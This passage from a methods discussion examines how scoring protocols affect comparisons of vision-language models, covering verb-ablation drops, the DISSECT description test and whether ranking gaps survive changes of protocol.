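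The drops are better evidence than the first column alone. Both of a model's scores include its ability, the effect of its scoring function and the interaction of the two. Subtracting one score from the other removes all three, as long as they don't depend on the verb. Comparing models in the same family removes only the common effect of the function. The subtraction also removes chance levels and any general advantage that the generative models got from their instructions.

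The second column adds support because, without the verb, the three models score within a point of each other despite using three different scoring functions. The ranking of the drops therefore doesn't depend much on whether they are measured in percentage points or log-odds, as it could if those scores were further apart. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain the differences between the drops. Neighbouring drops differ by 14.8 points, and the standard error of that difference can't exceed about 5.4 points on 1,264 items, however the models' answers overlap.

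The subtraction can't remove any effect the scoring function has on the use of the verb itself. CLIP's encoder may represent verbs in a way that a cosine with the whole caption barely reflects, much as some encoders could tell left from right only under another scoring function. The results therefore support only the claim that CLIP makes little use of the verb when scored by cosine. The size of Gemma's drop may also depend on the scoring function. With written ratings, Gemma scores only 47.0% on the items that include the verb. If its score without the verb stayed near 41%, the drop would be 6 points instead of 18, although the score without the verb would probably fall too.

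The test also assumes that removing the verb removes nothing else important, but "A table that has something done with plates and cups" is strange English, which some models may handle better than others. Kwon and colleagues add that the swap changes objects, participants and scenes together, so they don't regard it as a fully controlled causal test.

DISSECT offers a second comparison of this kind, between open and proprietary models. Each model answered the chemistry questions from the picture. It also described the picture and answered again from that description alone. All 15 open models scored 5.6 to 10.5 points higher from their own descriptions, while GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each gained 0.8 points.

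Unequal accuracy could explain part of this, because the gain shrinks as models improve. In the InternVL3 family, it falls from 9.9 to 6.5 points as accuracy rises from 34% to 62%. Extending that trend to GPT-5's 71% gives a gain of about 5.5 points, still far above 0.8. Extra computation does not account for it either, because the open models tested in this control gained at most 1.3 points over the ordinary procedure when they received both the picture and their own description in the second step. Kukreja and colleagues concede that the proprietary models may describe pictures to themselves before they answer, so the result shows a difference in behaviour but not its cause.

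### Gaps that survive a change of protocol

Raw scores can also support a claim across types if the gap between models is larger than the range of scores that reasonable protocols produce. The strict test compares the leading model's worst score with the other model's best. If the leading model's score is still higher, the order holds whichever tested protocol each model uses.

In Rosenthal and colleagues' results, for example, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores at least 72.7% on V\*Bench across 48 formats, while the proprietary GPT-5.2-mini scores at most 71.8%. Qwen therefore ranks higher whichever of the formats is used for each model. A paired test would still have to rule out luck in the choice of questions. The 48 formats are also variants of a single method, and the same study found that rankings from multiple-choice tests agreed only weakly with rankings from open answers.

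A less demanding criterion is that the order stays the same under every scoring function tried, with both models using the same function each time. The LLaMA sizes meet it, while LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B don't, and neither do LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3.5, which changed places between the full class list and open answers. On SAGE's nouns, GPT-4.1-mini led Gemma3-12B however the two were scored. The other two test sets give these leads:

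| Scoring | Verbs | Named entities |
|---|---|---|
| As in the main table | Gemma by 1.1 | GPT by 3.8 |
| Probability of "yes" for both | GPT by 2.8 | GPT by 5.1 |
| Written rating for both | GPT by 11.2 | GPT by 18.7 |

On nouns and named entities, GPT-4.1-mini leads even when its lowest score is compared with Gemma's highest. On verbs, Gemma leads by 1.1 points in the main table, but GPT-4.1-mini leads under both shared functions. Gemma's lead is well within sampling error, so the main table alone doesn't support a ranking.

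Both criteria depend on which protocols count as reasonable. If evaluators included the method that gave Qwen3-14B 21.1% on MMLU, the range would be 56 points wide and hardly any gap would exceed it. They can exclude such a method for reasons unrelated to the ranking, such as the model's answer not appearing at the position they score, but they should settle on those reasons before they see which model benefits. The set of protocols can also be too narrow, since agreement between two similar scoring functions doesn't prove that a comparison holds. Agreement between lettered and cloze scoring is stronger evidence, because those methods disagree far more than two ways of punctuating a list do.

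Dual encoders are the hardest to test this way because CLIP's score is always a cosine similarity, even when an evaluator varies the captions and candidates. The ranking on ImageNet is still fairly robust, since SigLIP 2 stayed ahead of GPT-4o both when GPT-4o gave free-form answers and when Kisel and colleagues corrected the labels.
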